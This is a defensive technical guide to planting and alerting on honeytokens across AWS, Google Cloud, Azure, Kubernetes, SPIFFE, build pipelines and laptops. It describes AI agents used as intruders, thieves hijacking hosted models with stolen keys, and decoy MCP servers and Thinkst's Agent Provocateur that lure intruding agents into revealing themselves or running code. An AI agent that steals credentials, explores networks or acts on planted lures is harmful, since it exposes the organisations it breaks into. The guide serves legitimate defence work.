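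The second alarm also helps the defender handle innocent reads. A backup tool that copies every secret each night will open the decoy each time, but it never uses the key. The defender can treat the tool's reads as routine and still take any use of the key seriously.

However, the first alarm may still signal an intrusion even if the second never sounds. If an agent has a 70% chance of opening the decoy secret and a 60% chance of trying a key it finds there, the first alarm sounds in 70% of intrusions and both sound in 42%. In 28%, only the first sounds, just as it would if a curious colleague opened the secret. The key helps the defender catch more intrusions only if the first alarm fails, in which case it still catches 42%.

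### Creating one on AWS, step by step

The online shop from the attack-graph example keeps its customer data in its production account. The shop's security team wants to put a decoy secret in the same account, with a planted key inside it.

The team first has to choose which account to create the key's user in. Atlassian recommends a new account for SPACECRAB. An empty account gives an intruder nothing to take if someone misconfigures permissions, and almost every event in its log deserves attention. A key from the production account, however, fits in with the other keys an intruder finds. Tracebit suggests that a key from any account the organisation owns is more plausible than one from an outside company's account.

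For this shop, the user and its key belong in a separate, empty account that the shop owns. The decoy secret, roles and buckets have to be in the production account, because an intruder there will never see them if they are stored anywhere else.

In the separate account, the team creates a user with no console password:

`aws iam create-user --user-name report-export`

It then saves this policy, which denies every action on every resource, in a file called `deny.json`:

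```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Deny", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

It attaches the policy, and only afterwards creates the key, so that the key never exists without the denial:

`aws iam put-user-policy --user-name report-export --policy-name access --policy-document file://deny.json`

`aws iam create-access-key --user-name report-export`

The last command prints the identifier and the secret half of the key. AWS shows the secret half only once. The team saves both in a file, switches to the production account and stores them as a secret:

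`aws secretsmanager create-secret --name prod/report-export/aws --secret-string file://key.json`

It then deletes the file, because a forgotten copy on an engineer's laptop would make it impossible to tell where a thief had found the key.

Finally, the team records the key's location, creation date and owner, for example the secret "prod/report-export/aws" in the production account, 3 November 2026, and the security engineer on call. The record also needs the key's identifier so that the team can match it to log entries. The team should keep the record outside the production account, because an intruder who found it there could use it as a list of things to avoid.

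The team should not put sensitive details in the user's name, because AWS cannot stop anyone who finds the key from looking up which user it belongs to. A hostname in the name is convenient for the defender, but it would also give the thief information. Tracebit therefore advises keeping such details in a separate database.

This procedure is too slow for thousands of keys. Atlassian's SPACECRAB automates it, and a script can request a new key for each machine or repository. Atlassian said the tool installed without trouble only about 80% of the time and advised users who had problems to delete it and try again.

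### Choosing a name

A honeytoken's name has to attract intruders without attracting colleagues. Atlassian suggests "AWS root user keys" for a decoy in an outside company's password store. Few people look there, so such an obvious name does little harm. In a production store that 50 engineers use, someone worried about security would probably open it.

Programs are easier to keep away from decoy secrets than people are. A program requests a secret by its exact name, so it will not open a decoy unless someone has put the decoy's name in its settings. Before using a name, the team can search the company's code to check that it does not already appear there. For people, it helps to choose a name that suggests useful access but is unrelated to any current team's work. For example, "prod/report-export/aws" sounds like it could open something valuable, but an engineer repairing the checkout page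 has no reason to try it.

The defender can tell the few people who manage the store which entries are decoys, and accept an occasional false alarm from other staff. A label reading "decoy, do not open" would prevent those false alarms, but an intruder could read it too.

### Google Cloud and Azure

The same plan works on the other two large cloud platforms, but the defender makes the identity harmless differently and looks for its use in different logs.

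| | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy identity | Service account with no roles | Application with a service principal and no role assignments |
| Planted credential | Service account key, in a file | Client secret, with the application's and the organisation's identifiers |
| Explicit denial | Deny policy on the project, folder or organisation | Customers cannot write one directly |
| Record of a use | Data Access logs, mostly off by default | Sign-in log for service principals |
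| Record of a read secret | Data Access log for Secret Manager | Key Vault log, once the customer switches it on |

On Google Cloud, the defender creates a service account, grants it no permissions and downloads a key. Google allows ten keys per service account and, by default, 100 service accounts per project, so a project can hold 1,000 planted keys unless the customer requests a higher limit. Google blocks the creation of service account keys by default for organisations that joined since May 2024, so they have to make an exception first. A deny policy overrides grants, as it does on AWS, but it can deny only the permissions that Google has listed, so using an empty project for the honeytokens is even more important than using an empty account on AWS.

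Google Cloud leaves most Data Access logs off until the customer enables them, including the log that records who opened a secret. A decoy secret in a project with the default settings would therefore raise no alarm.

On Azure, a program that signs in as a service principal needs the client secret and two identifiers, one for the application and one for the organisation. A thief could do little with the secret alone, so the defender plants all three together. The intruder's first use of them is the sign-in, which Microsoft logs even if the service principal has no permissions and the intruder never reaches a resource. Client secrets created in Azure's web portal last at most two years, so the defender needs to replace a planted one before it expires.

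Azure customers cannot write their own explicit deny rules, so a decoy there is safe only as long as nobody grants it any permissions. The defender has to check the decoy's role assignments regularly and raise an alarm when they change.

### How a decoy can gain real permissions

A honeytoken with real permissions gives the intruder a way in. It can gain those permissions by accident if a colleague adds the decoy user to a group or a script attaches a standard policy to every user in the account.

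On AWS, a decoy user can also gain access by a less obvious route, because a bucket or secret can have its own policy on who may use it. If a bucket's policy lets every identity in the organisation read it, a decoy user with no policy attached can read it too. Tracebit therefore warns against relying on the absence of permissions. An explicit denial on the user blocks access by both routes.

Trend Micro's *Canary Access Token*, the security vendor's instructions for creating the same kind of honeytoken, takes the weaker approach. It attaches no policy to the decoy user, and its test fails any decoy user that has one. An organisation that follows Tracebit's advice and adds a policy that denies access would therefore fail that test. Adding the policy is still the better choice, and the organisation can record the failed test as an exception.

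Further limits can back up the denial in case someone removes it:

- A permissions boundary caps what one user or role can do, whatever other policies allow.
- A service control policy caps what a whole account can do. It does not bind the organisation's management account, so decoys should not be created there.
- An empty account leaves little to steal if both of the others fail, although an intruder could still run up a bill in it.

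Some defenders give a decoy a few permissions to see what a thief does with them. In 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key on GitHub that could run AI models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that about 40 days later, thieves sent the models more than 75,000 prompts in two days.

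Permiso could read the prompts and learned that the thieves were probably running a chatbot service for sexual role-play. A small part of the role-play concerned child sexual abuse. AWS had warned Permiso about the leaked key on the first day but did not restrict it until several weeks later. A company that gives a decoy key such permissions may therefore pay for crimes it could have prevented. It can learn much of this from failed requests, which show what the thief was trying to do.

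Decoy secrets and buckets can go wrong in a similar way. Someone may paste a real password into a decoy secret to make it convincing, which the defender can prevent by inventing every value. A colleague may also find an almost empty bucket and start storing files there. A policy that lets nobody write to the bucket is enough to prevent this.

### What planted keys have caught

Several experiments have measured how quickly thieves try the keys they find. In the leak experiment that Bourke and Grzelak published in 2018, thieves first tried the keys leaked on the code-hosting service after 30 minutes, give or take 15 seconds. Bourke and Grzelak thought new files probably took half an hour to appear in the site's search, so the thieves' programs may have reacted almost at once.

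*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which six rented machines stole 53 planted AWS keys from a fleet of honeypots over six days. The machines tried to use each key on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of stealing it.

| Experiment | Where the keys lay | Time until someone tried them |
|---|---|---|
| Bourke and Grzelak, 2018 | Code-hosting service | 30 minutes |
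| Bourke and Grzelak, 2018 | Text-sharing site | 12 to about 48 hours |
| Permiso, 2024, in SC Media | GitHub | Minutes |
| hrbrmstr, 2026 | Honeypot servers | Ten seconds |

The table shows that automated thieves can try a key before any person could respond. It doesn't prove that thieves have become faster, because the places where the keys were left differ too much. In all four cases strangers could reach the keys, so the results are weak evidence of how often an intruder inside an account touches a decoy.

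The evidence that honeytokens expose real intruders consists mostly of single cases reported by vendors. Thinkst says that one of its tokens revealed a breach at Grafana, a software company, and Tracebit says that planted AWS keys exposed the breach of CircleCI, which runs other companies' software builds. Both firms have a reason to mention successes, and neither says how many intruders passed a decoy without touching it. Bourke and Grzelak write that security testers become nervous when they learn that a company uses honeytokens, and may even leave real credentials alone, but give no figures.

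The largest experiment so far put the keys in AI prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that HD Moore's team at Dragos, which sells security software for industrial systems, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials. The credentials included working AWS keys for empty accounts, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

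The keys revealed thefts at three companies that run AI models for others. None of the three had known about them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some of them within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the attackers listed buckets and searched Secrets Manager and Parameter Store. They then tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock and to create new users, which would have let them keep their access. In an account with decoy secrets, the search of Secrets Manager could have raised a second alarm before the attempt to create users. On 1 November the attackers began to use ARTEX, the agent framework from the GitHub thefts, but only to check that their keys still worked.

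Because each key had gone out in only one prompt, Dragos could tell which company had received it and when. Every request sent during a few short periods had leaked, including some that the company had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos inferred that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. This cause is unconfirmed, but Dragos could not have inferred it if every prompt had contained the same key. The unique keys also linked two of the thefts, because the attacker used keys from both companies together from one rented server.

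The couple of hundred stolen keys can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because most of the two million prompts presumably never reached a thief, and a thief who copied prompts without trying the keys would have gone unnoticed. Dragos also needed more keys than most organisations could manage by hand.

Some of the touches came from resellers of AI services, which had logged customers' prompts and opened the links in them, rather than from intruders in the usual sense. Dragos also says that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore as saying that any attempt to use the planted items meant "someone, somewhere in the AI ecosystem had seen the original prompt". After a touch, the defender still has to find out who saw the prompt and whether they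 had broken in.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) gives the findings some outside support. OpenRouter passes customers' prompts to many AI providers. After its own investigation, it dropped three of them and withdrew the "zero data retention" label, a promise not to store prompts, from 125 of the connections it offers. It has not said whether the three are the ones Dragos caught. The company is now adapting Dragos's method to test its providers continuously.

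## Placing honeytokens where workloads get their credentials

An unattended program gets its credentials from the machine or cluster it runs on. An intruder who takes over the program can look for credentials in the same places. A honeytoken planted there can warn the defender early and show which machine the intruder reached.

Legitimate software uses most of these places all day, so a request to the real interface is no sign of an intruder. A defender can instead plant a honeytoken, something no program needs, beside the real credential. Watching the real interface for odd behaviour is also possible, but that is ordinary monitoring and produces more false alarms.

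| Where software gets its credential | What a defender can plant | What a defender can only watch | Touch that raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and environment variables | An access key in a spare file or unused variable | Reads of the real credentials | Reading the decoy file, or using the key |
| Metadata service | An access key in the machine's start-up text | Requests for the machine's own credentials | Using the key |
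| Kubernetes token | A token for a decoy service account | Use of a working program's token | Reading the stored token, or using it |
| Federation from cluster to cloud | A decoy role that accepts the cluster's identities | Exchanges for real roles | An exchange for the decoy role |
| SPIFFE Workload API | An identity that no program needs | Calls from running programs | Asking for that identity by name, or using it |

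### Files, variables and the metadata service

The simplest source of credentials is a file on disk or an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. AWS's software libraries search several places in order and stop at the first valid credentials. These places usually include environment variables, the shared credentials file, cluster tokens and the metadata service. According to AWS's *IMDS credential provider*, the libraries try the metadata service only after several other sources.

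A defender has to know this order, because a decoy in the wrong place can break real software. Suppose a billing program gets its credentials from the metadata service, and someone puts a planted key in the variables `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. The library finds the planted key first and uses it, so the billing program stops working and each failed request raises a false alarm.

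The planted key therefore belongs where the libraries do not search by default. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, suggests several such places in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*. One is a profile called "backup" in the real credentials file. A program loads that profile only if it requests it by name. Others are a spare copy of a settings file and an unused variable on a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. The variable needs a name that neither the function nor the libraries read.

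Software on an AWS virtual machine can get credentials from the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, a local address that only software on that machine can reach. In the newer version of the service, a program first requests a session token, then sends it with a request for the credentials of the machine's role. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that the reply contains an access key ID, a secret access key, a security token and an expiry time. New credentials are ready at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

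The EC2 instance metadata service does not check which program is requesting credentials. packetmischief.ca's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes AWS's warning that potentially any software on the machine can view the metadata. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected temporary credentials from a metadata service. CloudTrail does not record requests to the EC2 service because they never leave the machine.

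A customer cannot add a decoy role to the service's list, because a machine has only one role. But the service also returns "user data", text that the customer writes, often a start-up script. The customer could plant a key in a comment there without affecting the script, and an intruder who tried the key would raise an alarm. Another option is a spare machine that runs no programs and has a role with no permissions, so nobody should use that role's credentials.

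Defenders can monitor where a working machine's credentials are used. A request signed with them from an address outside the company is worth investigating, but it could also be legitimate traffic that took an unusual network route.

### Kubernetes tokens

Kubernetes runs software in pods, which are groups of one or more containers, on a cluster of machines called nodes. Each pod has a service account, and by default Kubernetes puts a token for that account in a file inside the pod. Software in the pod presents this token when it calls the Kubernetes API. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* says the token has a limited life and stops working when the pod is deleted.

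A planted token needs to last long enough for an intruder to find it. The defender can create a decoy service account with no roles, then a Secret, the Kubernetes object for sensitive data, that refers to the account. Kubernetes fills the Secret with a token that does not expire. The defender can leave the Secret for an intruder to find, copy the token into a file, or do both. If the cluster's audit log is on and covers these requests, it records who reads the Secret through the API and any request made with the token.

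The decoy account can still read a public document about how the cluster issues tokens, as every Kubernetes service account can, but this does little harm. Kubernetes's usual permission system has no deny rules to override a role that a colleague grants to the decoy, so the defender has to watch for such grants.

A pod's own token can sometimes serve as a honeytoken too. Kubernetes supplies one even if the program never calls the Kubernetes API. The defender can give that pod a separate service account with no roles and check that none of its containers uses the token. Any request made with the token should then raise an alarm. Kubernetes renews the token from outside the pod, so renewal does not cause a false alarm. The usual advice is to turn the token off, which is safer if nobody will monitor its use.

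### From a cluster identity to a cloud role

A program in a cluster often needs access to cloud resources, for example to read invoices from a bucket. Federation lets it exchange its cluster identity for a cloud credential, so nobody has to store an access key in the pod.

AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts* describes one way for a program in a Kubernetes pod to get AWS credentials. The cluster signs a token for the pod, the program sends the token to AWS, and AWS returns temporary credentials for a role. The example role in AWS's *Assign IAM roles to Kubernetes service accounts* has a trust policy that names one service account in one namespace (a named division of the cluster).

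A decoy role with an open trust policy suits this arrangement. The defender lets the billing pod's service account assume the role, attaches an explicit denial of every action, and adds a profile to the pod's AWS settings file:

```
[profile finance-export]
role_arn = arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/finance-export
web_identity_token_file = /var/run/secrets/eks.amazonaws.com/serviceaccount/token
```

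The billing program uses its normal settings and ignores this profile. An intruder who tries the profile sends the pod's real token to AWS and receives a credential that has no permissions. The audit log records the exchange, including the pod's namespace and service account. A trust policy that rejects the exchange would also keep the intruder out, but the defender would have to test that the failed attempt appears in the log, because the caller has not yet authenticated to AWS.

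Other forms of federation leave less room for a decoy. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* describes a program on each node that gives pods credentials from a local address. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a metadata server that intercepts programs' requests for credentials on Google's managed clusters. Real programs use both services constantly, so a defender can watch them but should plant decoys in nearby files. For clusters elsewhere, Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with Kubernetes* describes a token exchange, so a planted settings file pointing to a decoy service account could work there too.

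### The SPIFFE Workload API

A newly started program has no secret to prove its identity, so SPIFFE forbids its workload API from requiring one. The program connects to a local endpoint, usually a socket that only processes on the same machine can reach, and the server identifies the caller without the caller's help.

SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs* explains that SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE, identifies the calling process using information from the operating system's kernel. Teleport's *Workload Identity API & Workload Attestation* describes how the server does this in a cluster. It finds which pod the process belongs to, then requests details of that pod from the node. If the caller is entitled to an identity, the server returns a short-lived certificate and its private key. Otherwise, it should return the error "PermissionDenied".

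An intruder who runs commands inside the billing pod may pass this check as the billing program, so a call to the real API does not reveal the intruder.

We know of no documented deployment of decoys behind the SPIFFE Workload API, though one may exist. We can infer from the specification how one could work, and the details differ for certificates and signed tokens.

In SPIFFE, a request for certificates has no parameters, and the server returns every identity the caller is entitled to. If the defender gave the billing program a decoy identity, the real program would receive it at every renewal, so fetching it could not count as a touch. The alarm would have to come from the services the intruder contacts with the decoy certificate, and each of them would have to recognise the identity, refuse it and report it. The billing program would also have to pick the right certificate from the two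 it receives.

A request for a signed token can name the identity that the caller wants. A defender could reserve a name for a nonexistent program, mention it in a settings file, and raise an alarm when any process requests a token for it. The server would refuse the request, so the intruder would gain nothing. This works only if the server logs the requested name even when it refuses, and if the intruder asks for the decoy by name instead of accepting every identity the server offers.

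An alarm on every refusal would raise many more false alarms, because a program that starts before an administrator has set up its identity gets the same error and may keep retrying.

Defenders could also put a decoy socket in pods that do not use SPIFFE. They would have to run a small server behind it and make sure that health checks do not connect to it.

### Koney: an alarm when a file is read

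In most of these designs, an intruder can read a planted credential without raising an alarm. Software on the machine can close part of this gap by reporting the read itself. *Koney* (Kahlhofer, Golinelli and Rass, 2025) describes an open-source tool that does this for Kubernetes. Kahlhofer works at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software and has published a worked example that connects the tool to its own product.

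The defender writes a policy that gives the decoy's path and contents, selects the pods, and says how to plant and watch the file. The following version, adapted from that example, puts a planted AWS key into the pods of an online shop's checkout service:

```
apiVersion: research.dynatrace.com/v1alpha1
kind: DeceptionPolicy
metadata:
  name: checkout-aws-file
spec:
  mutateExisting: true
  traps:
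    - filesystemHoneytoken:
        filePath: /run/secrets/.aws/credentials
        readOnly: true
        fileContent: |
          [prod]
          aws_access_key_id = <identifier of the planted key>
          aws_secret_access_key = <its secret half>
      match:
        any:
          - resources:
              selector:
                matchLabels:
                  app: checkout
      decoyDeployment:
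        strategy: containerExec
      captorDeployment:
        strategy: tetragon
```

New checkout pods receive the file automatically, and the `mutateExisting` setting applies the policy to pods already running. AWS's libraries don't normally look at the file's path, so the checkout program should not load the key by mistake.

Koney then does the following:

1. It runs a command in each matching container to create the file, and checks the result.
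2. It asks Tetragon, a separate monitoring program, to watch that path. Tetragon uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel.
3. When a process opens and reads the file, its request passes through the kernel. Tetragon notices the path and notifies Koney.
4. Koney looks up the event in Tetragon's log and writes an alert.

In Dynatrace's test, someone opened a command line in a container, listed the folder and displayed the file. The resulting alert showed the pod, the container, the node, the program that read the file (`cat`) and the user it ran as. A defender would know where to look even if the intruder never tried the key.

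The keys in Dynatrace's example are made up, so AWS would not recognise them, and only reading the file dependably raises an alarm. If the file held a genuine key with no permissions, using the key could raise a second alarm.

| | Alarm on reading | Alarm on use |
|---|---|---|
| What raises it | A process reads the file | Someone signs a request with the key |
| Who notices | Software on the node | The cloud provider |
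| What it identifies | Pod, container and process | Key, network address and attempted action |
| Reported delay | Up to about 30 seconds before Koney processes the event | 2 to 30 minutes for Thinkst's hosted AWS keys |
| What it misses | Copies that someone reads elsewhere | Thieves who never try the key |

The 30-second figure comes from the 2025 version of Koney, which read Tetragon's log at that interval. The delay of 2 to 30 minutes for Thinkst's keys comes from Zeltser. Suppose an agent reads the file, tries the key ten seconds later and copies customer data six minutes after the read. The read alarm is ready within 30 seconds, at least five and a half minutes before the copying. The use alarm arrives between 2 minutes 10 seconds and 30 minutes 10 seconds after the read, which could be anywhere from nearly four minutes before the copying to about 24 minutes after it.

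As with a decoy secret, reading a decoy file is weaker evidence of an intruder than using the credential in it. A backup program or virus scanner may open every file in a container, and an engineer may open the decoy to check that it is in place.

Koney needs a shell and a writable disk to create the file by command, and many containers have neither. It can instead mount the file as a volume, but Kubernetes then has to restart the pods. On a busy cluster, Tetragon may drop events to protect the kernel from overload, and if it drops the event for a read of the file, no alarm is raised. In one test, Koney's own commands set off AWS's threat detection, since malware also runs commands in containers. Koney also needs broad permissions on the cluster, so an intruder who took it over could do serious damage.

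Kahlhofer and colleagues showed Koney to six security engineers on their own team but did not test whether it catches intruders. Their work is good evidence that a read alarm is practical to build, but it doesn't yet show how often one would go off in a real attack.

A defender can also use an outside service to send an alert when a honeytoken is read. In Isovalent's *Tutorial*, Tetragon opens a Canarytokens web link when it detects the event, and Canarytokens then sends the alert.

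### A separate credential for each pod

The use alarm shows where the key was stolen only if the key was stored in a single place. The policy above copies the same key into every checkout pod, so the use alarm can't identify the compromised pod unless the read alarm also works.

Suppose the shop has 200 pods split evenly among ten services. Each pod holds three real credentials, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to inspect a pod. Someone tries a planted key from an unknown address.

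| How the shop distributed its planted keys | Pods that may be the source | Time to inspect them | Real credentials to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all pods | 200 | 50 hours | Up to 600 |
| One key per service | 20 | 5 hours | Up to 60 |
| One key per pod | 1 | 15 minutes | 3 |

Frequent pod replacement makes the theft of a shared key even harder to trace. If the shop replaces every pod once a day and has used the shared key for 30 days, 6,000 pods have held it, and 5,800 of them no longer exist. The team would have to search old logs to learn what happened in the deleted pods. With separate keys, the team has to keep the record of which pod held each key even after Kubernetes deletes the pod, because a thief may try the key later.

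The intruder may have moved on from the pod that the key identifies, so the last row is only a starting point for assessing the damage. Several keys used from one address would suggest that the intruder reached several pods or found a common source, such as the program that distributes the keys.

Separate keys take more work. Koney writes the same contents to every pod that a policy selects, so each key would need its own policy. One key per service is a reasonable compromise for a team that does this by hand, especially if read alarms identify the pod. A team that automates this can issue a key for each pod, or a temporary credential with the pod's name in the session label. A central program should issue them, because an intruder in a pod that can create its own decoys would gain that permission.

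A pod's ordinary Kubernetes token already contains the names of the pod and its node, so a honeytoken made from one is already unique. The federation decoy is less precise because it identifies only the service account, which many pods may share.

### Build pipelines and developer laptops

A build pipeline automatically tests and publishes a company's software. The machines that run it often hold credentials for code, packages and the cloud. Developers' laptops hold many of the same credentials, so both are attractive targets for malware.

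Shai-Hulud is a worm that steals credentials and spreads through software packages, mainly on npm, the public registry for JavaScript. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* lists the targets of a 2026 version, including AWS credentials files, environment variables, the tokens used for federation, and the settings that connect AI agents to tools. The worm could also steal a honeytoken placed in any of those locations. Unit 42 reports that someone has released the source code of a version called Mini Shai-Hulud, so other attackers can now copy it.

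The Shai-Hulud worm is easier to catch with honeytokens than an attacker who only stores the credentials he finds. The worm searched the whole disk and tested the credentials it found, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase*, which GitGuardian wrote about its own honeytokens. GitGuardian says such programs test a credential within seconds.

Since June 2026, GitGuardian has offered to plant decoy keys on laptops through device management software, which companies already use to install programs and settings. If a user deletes a decoy, the software replaces it at the next synchronisation. When someone tries the key, the alert shows which laptop and file it came from. The company says this can cover several thousand laptops, but doesn't say how many real thefts it has detected.

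So far, these honeytokens are only AWS keys. GitGuardian is working on decoys for Kubernetes settings and package registries, and gives lower priority to Google Cloud and Azure because the thieves it studied rarely collect those credentials. A firm that uses only Azure might therefore plant an AWS key, if the key would not look odd on its laptops.

In a pipeline, a planted key can sit in a spare settings file or a variable that no step uses. If a company runs 400 builds a day and leaves one shared key in place for 30 days, an alarm could come from any of 12,000 builds. If the first step of each run instead requests a new key, and the company records the run's number with it, the company can trace an alarm to one build and the code changes in it. The pipeline must not copy the key into its public logs or the finished package, because strangers will find it there and set off alarms.

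A planted key might not have exposed the start of the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages. According to Akamai, the attackers submitted a code change that placed malicious files in the pipeline's cache. Eight hours later, an ordinary release ran their code, which took tokens from the build machine's memory and exchanged them for permission to publish packages. The attackers needed only the pipeline's own short-lived tokens, so they could have published without trying a decoy. Malware that searched the laptops of developers who installed the packages could still have picked up a planted key.

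### Decoy tools and a service that talks to agents

Many coding agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing and calling them. The agent's settings file lists the available MCP servers, so an intruder on a developer's laptop can read it to see which services the agent reaches.

Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* shows how to add a decoy entry to that list. The entry, called "vault", points to a small web program that imitates an MCP server. The program offers two fake tools, one for reading secrets and one for querying a production database.

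Reading the settings file raises no alarm by itself. The decoy reports three kinds of request:

- **Opening a session.** Somebody has connected to the server.
- **Listing its tools.** The visitor is finding out what the server offers.
- **Calling a tool.** The visitor has chosen a tool and supplied details, such as a database query or the name of a secret.

A call is the strongest sign of intent, and its details may show what the intruder wants. If the intruder asks for a secret, the server can return a planted AWS key, and a later attempt to use the key raises another alarm. The intruder controls the text of the call, so the defender should treat it as untrusted, especially if another agent will read the alert.

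The organisation's own agent reads the same settings and would connect to the decoy at the start of every session. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Zeltser prevents this by adding the decoy to a list of disabled servers. If colleagues share the settings file through a code repository, each of them needs to disable the decoy too. With a separate web address for each laptop, defenders could tell whose settings the intruder read.

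Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) introduces Agent Provocateur, a web service on one of the company's decoy machines that converses with intruding agents. When an agent exploring the network finds the service, which only imitates a language model, the service offers to help with the agent's task and asks it questions, such as what it plans to do next or which user account it is running under.

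This service is a honeypot, but honeytokens can lead agents to it. For example, the defender can leave a text file describing the service on an internal wiki or shared drive. The service's questions also help distinguish agents from ordinary network scanners, which might connect but would not normally answer.

Thinkst says that agents using a range of open and leading commercial models fell for the service 100% of the time on its internal test networks. Thinkst sells the service, and its announcement doesn't include the number of runs or details of the networks. The rate in a real company could be much lower, because an agent with a working credential may never explore the local network.

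The agent's answers are less reliable than the alarm. In one test, the agent gave an invented identifying key for its machine. The conversation is good evidence that an agent is present, but a defender should check every name and address the agent gives against the logs.

Thinkst has also persuaded agents to download and run code that gave the service command-line control of the agent's machine. This goes well beyond early warning. The machine may belong to another victim or to the defender's own company, so an organisation would need legal advice before trying this outside a test network.

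## Turning a touch into an alarm in time

Once the honeytokens are in place, the defender needs a way to get alerts from the provider's audit log to whoever is on call. On AWS, CloudTrail records the request that touched the honeytoken. A trail, the setting that makes CloudTrail deliver its records, sends the record to EventBridge, which routes events between programs. An EventBridge rule picks out the records that concern honeytokens, and a notification service sends the alert.

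### One touch, from request to pager

Suppose an intruder has opened the online shop's decoy secret, "prod/report-export/aws", and found the planted key inside. At 02:14:07 the intruder asks AWS whose key it is. A shortened, invented version of the record looks like this:

```
{
  "eventID": "7c1e-example",
  "eventTime": "2026-11-19T02:14:07Z",
  "eventSource": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "GetCallerIdentity",
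  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.24",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.31.4",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "IAMUser",
    "userName": "report-export",
    "accessKeyId": "AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE"
  }
}
```

The time is when the request was made, not when the record was delivered. The identity is the decoy user, and the shop can tell from the key's identifier which copy the intruder found. The address shows where the request came from, although it may belong to a rented server or another victim. The client is listed as the AWS command-line tool, but the caller's software supplies that text, so an intruder can change it.

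The rule compares each record with the shop's register, the list in which the security team noted where it put every honeytoken:

```
when a record arrives:
    if we have already handled this eventID, stop

    look in the register for
        the caller's key identifier
        the secret, role or bucket named in the request
        any decoy named in the error message

    if one of them is there:
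        page the honeytoken's owner with
            its location, the time of the touch,
            the caller, the action, the address and the client
```

The first line is there because CloudTrail, as AWS notes, occasionally delivers the same event twice with the same identifier. The error message matters because the record of a refused request may omit the request's details and name the decoy only in that message. A rule that checked only the details would then miss the attempt.

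For one or two honeytokens, EventBridge can match the record itself and pass it to Amazon SNS, which sends email notifications. With hundreds of planted keys, a small Lambda program that searches the register is easier to keep up to date than a rule that lists every key. Tracebit's *How do I detect an attacker in my AWS environment?* calls email the quickest option to set up, but says most teams later send the alarm to a chat channel or a paging service. The shop needs a paging service because nobody there reads email at two in the morning.

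The message should include both the time of the touch and the time it was sent. Otherwise, an engineer who reads "planted key used" at 02:17 will assume the key has just been used. If the touch was 25 minutes ago, the engineer should start by looking for damage.

An older method, described in Rapid7's instructions, uses CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, instead of EventBridge. CloudTrail copies its records to CloudWatch, where a filter counts those that contain the planted key's identifier or the decoy's user name. An alarm goes off when the count reaches one within a minute. This still works, but the alarm shows only that the count has risen, so the engineer has to open the log to find the address and the action.

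### Settings that can stop the alarm

A defender can build all of this correctly and still get no alarm, because several AWS defaults don't suit honeytokens. EventBridge receives no records of requests unless the account has a trail with logging switched on. The CloudTrail console lists recent events even without a trail, so an engineer may see the touch there and wrongly conclude that the alarm will follow.

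The rule's own state causes a less obvious failure. AWS uses the term "management events" for requests that concern an account's identities and resources, and it separates those that change something from those that only read. AWS explains that a rule in the normal "enabled" state does not match the read-only ones. Checking an identity, opening a secret and assuming a role all count as read-only, so a normal rule misses all three. The defender has to give the rule a different state:

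`aws events put-rule --name honeytoken-touched --event-pattern file://pattern.json --state ENABLED_WITH_ALL_CLOUDTRAIL_MANAGEMENT_EVENTS`

According to AWS, customers can set this state only from the command line or through CloudFormation, its tool for creating resources from a template. Puthran and Park point out in *Introducing support for read-only management events in Amazon EventBridge* that the trail also has to include read-only events.

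Decoy buckets also need their extra logging, because AWS counts opening a file as a "data event", not a management event. Tracebit says confusing the two is the most common reason home-made AWS honeytokens fail. The defender can log data events for the decoy bucket alone, which costs very little because almost nobody opens its files. A rule in the normal state matches data events once the trail records them.

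Each EventBridge rule works in one AWS region, which is a group of data centres. AWS's *Why didn't my CloudTrail logs capture IAM user activity?* explains that CloudTrail logs an attempt to assume a role in the region where the caller made the request. An intruder can use a planted key in a region where the shop has never run anything, so the shop needs a trail that covers every region and a rule in each one.

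The shop also has to watch two accounts, because the planted key belongs to a user in the separate, empty account and the decoy secret is in the production account. For decoy roles, the shop should run the rule in every account it owns, because AWS also logs requests for these roles in the caller's account. The rules can forward matching events to one central account, where a single program searches the register. Both the forwarding rule and the receiving rule need the special state, or the read-only events won't reach the program.

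### Which acts of reconnaissance can raise an alarm

A good trigger is a request whose record names one honeytoken. Four touches on AWS meet that test:

| Touch | Where the record names the honeytoken | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| Using a planted key for an identity check | The caller's key identifier | Management, read-only |
| Opening a decoy secret | The requested secret | Management, read-only |
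| Trying to assume a decoy role | The requested role | Management, read-only |
| Opening a file in a decoy bucket | The requested bucket | Data |

An agent usually runs the identity check first. If it skips the check and tries to list buckets instead, it still triggers the alarm, because the rule matches the key regardless of the action.

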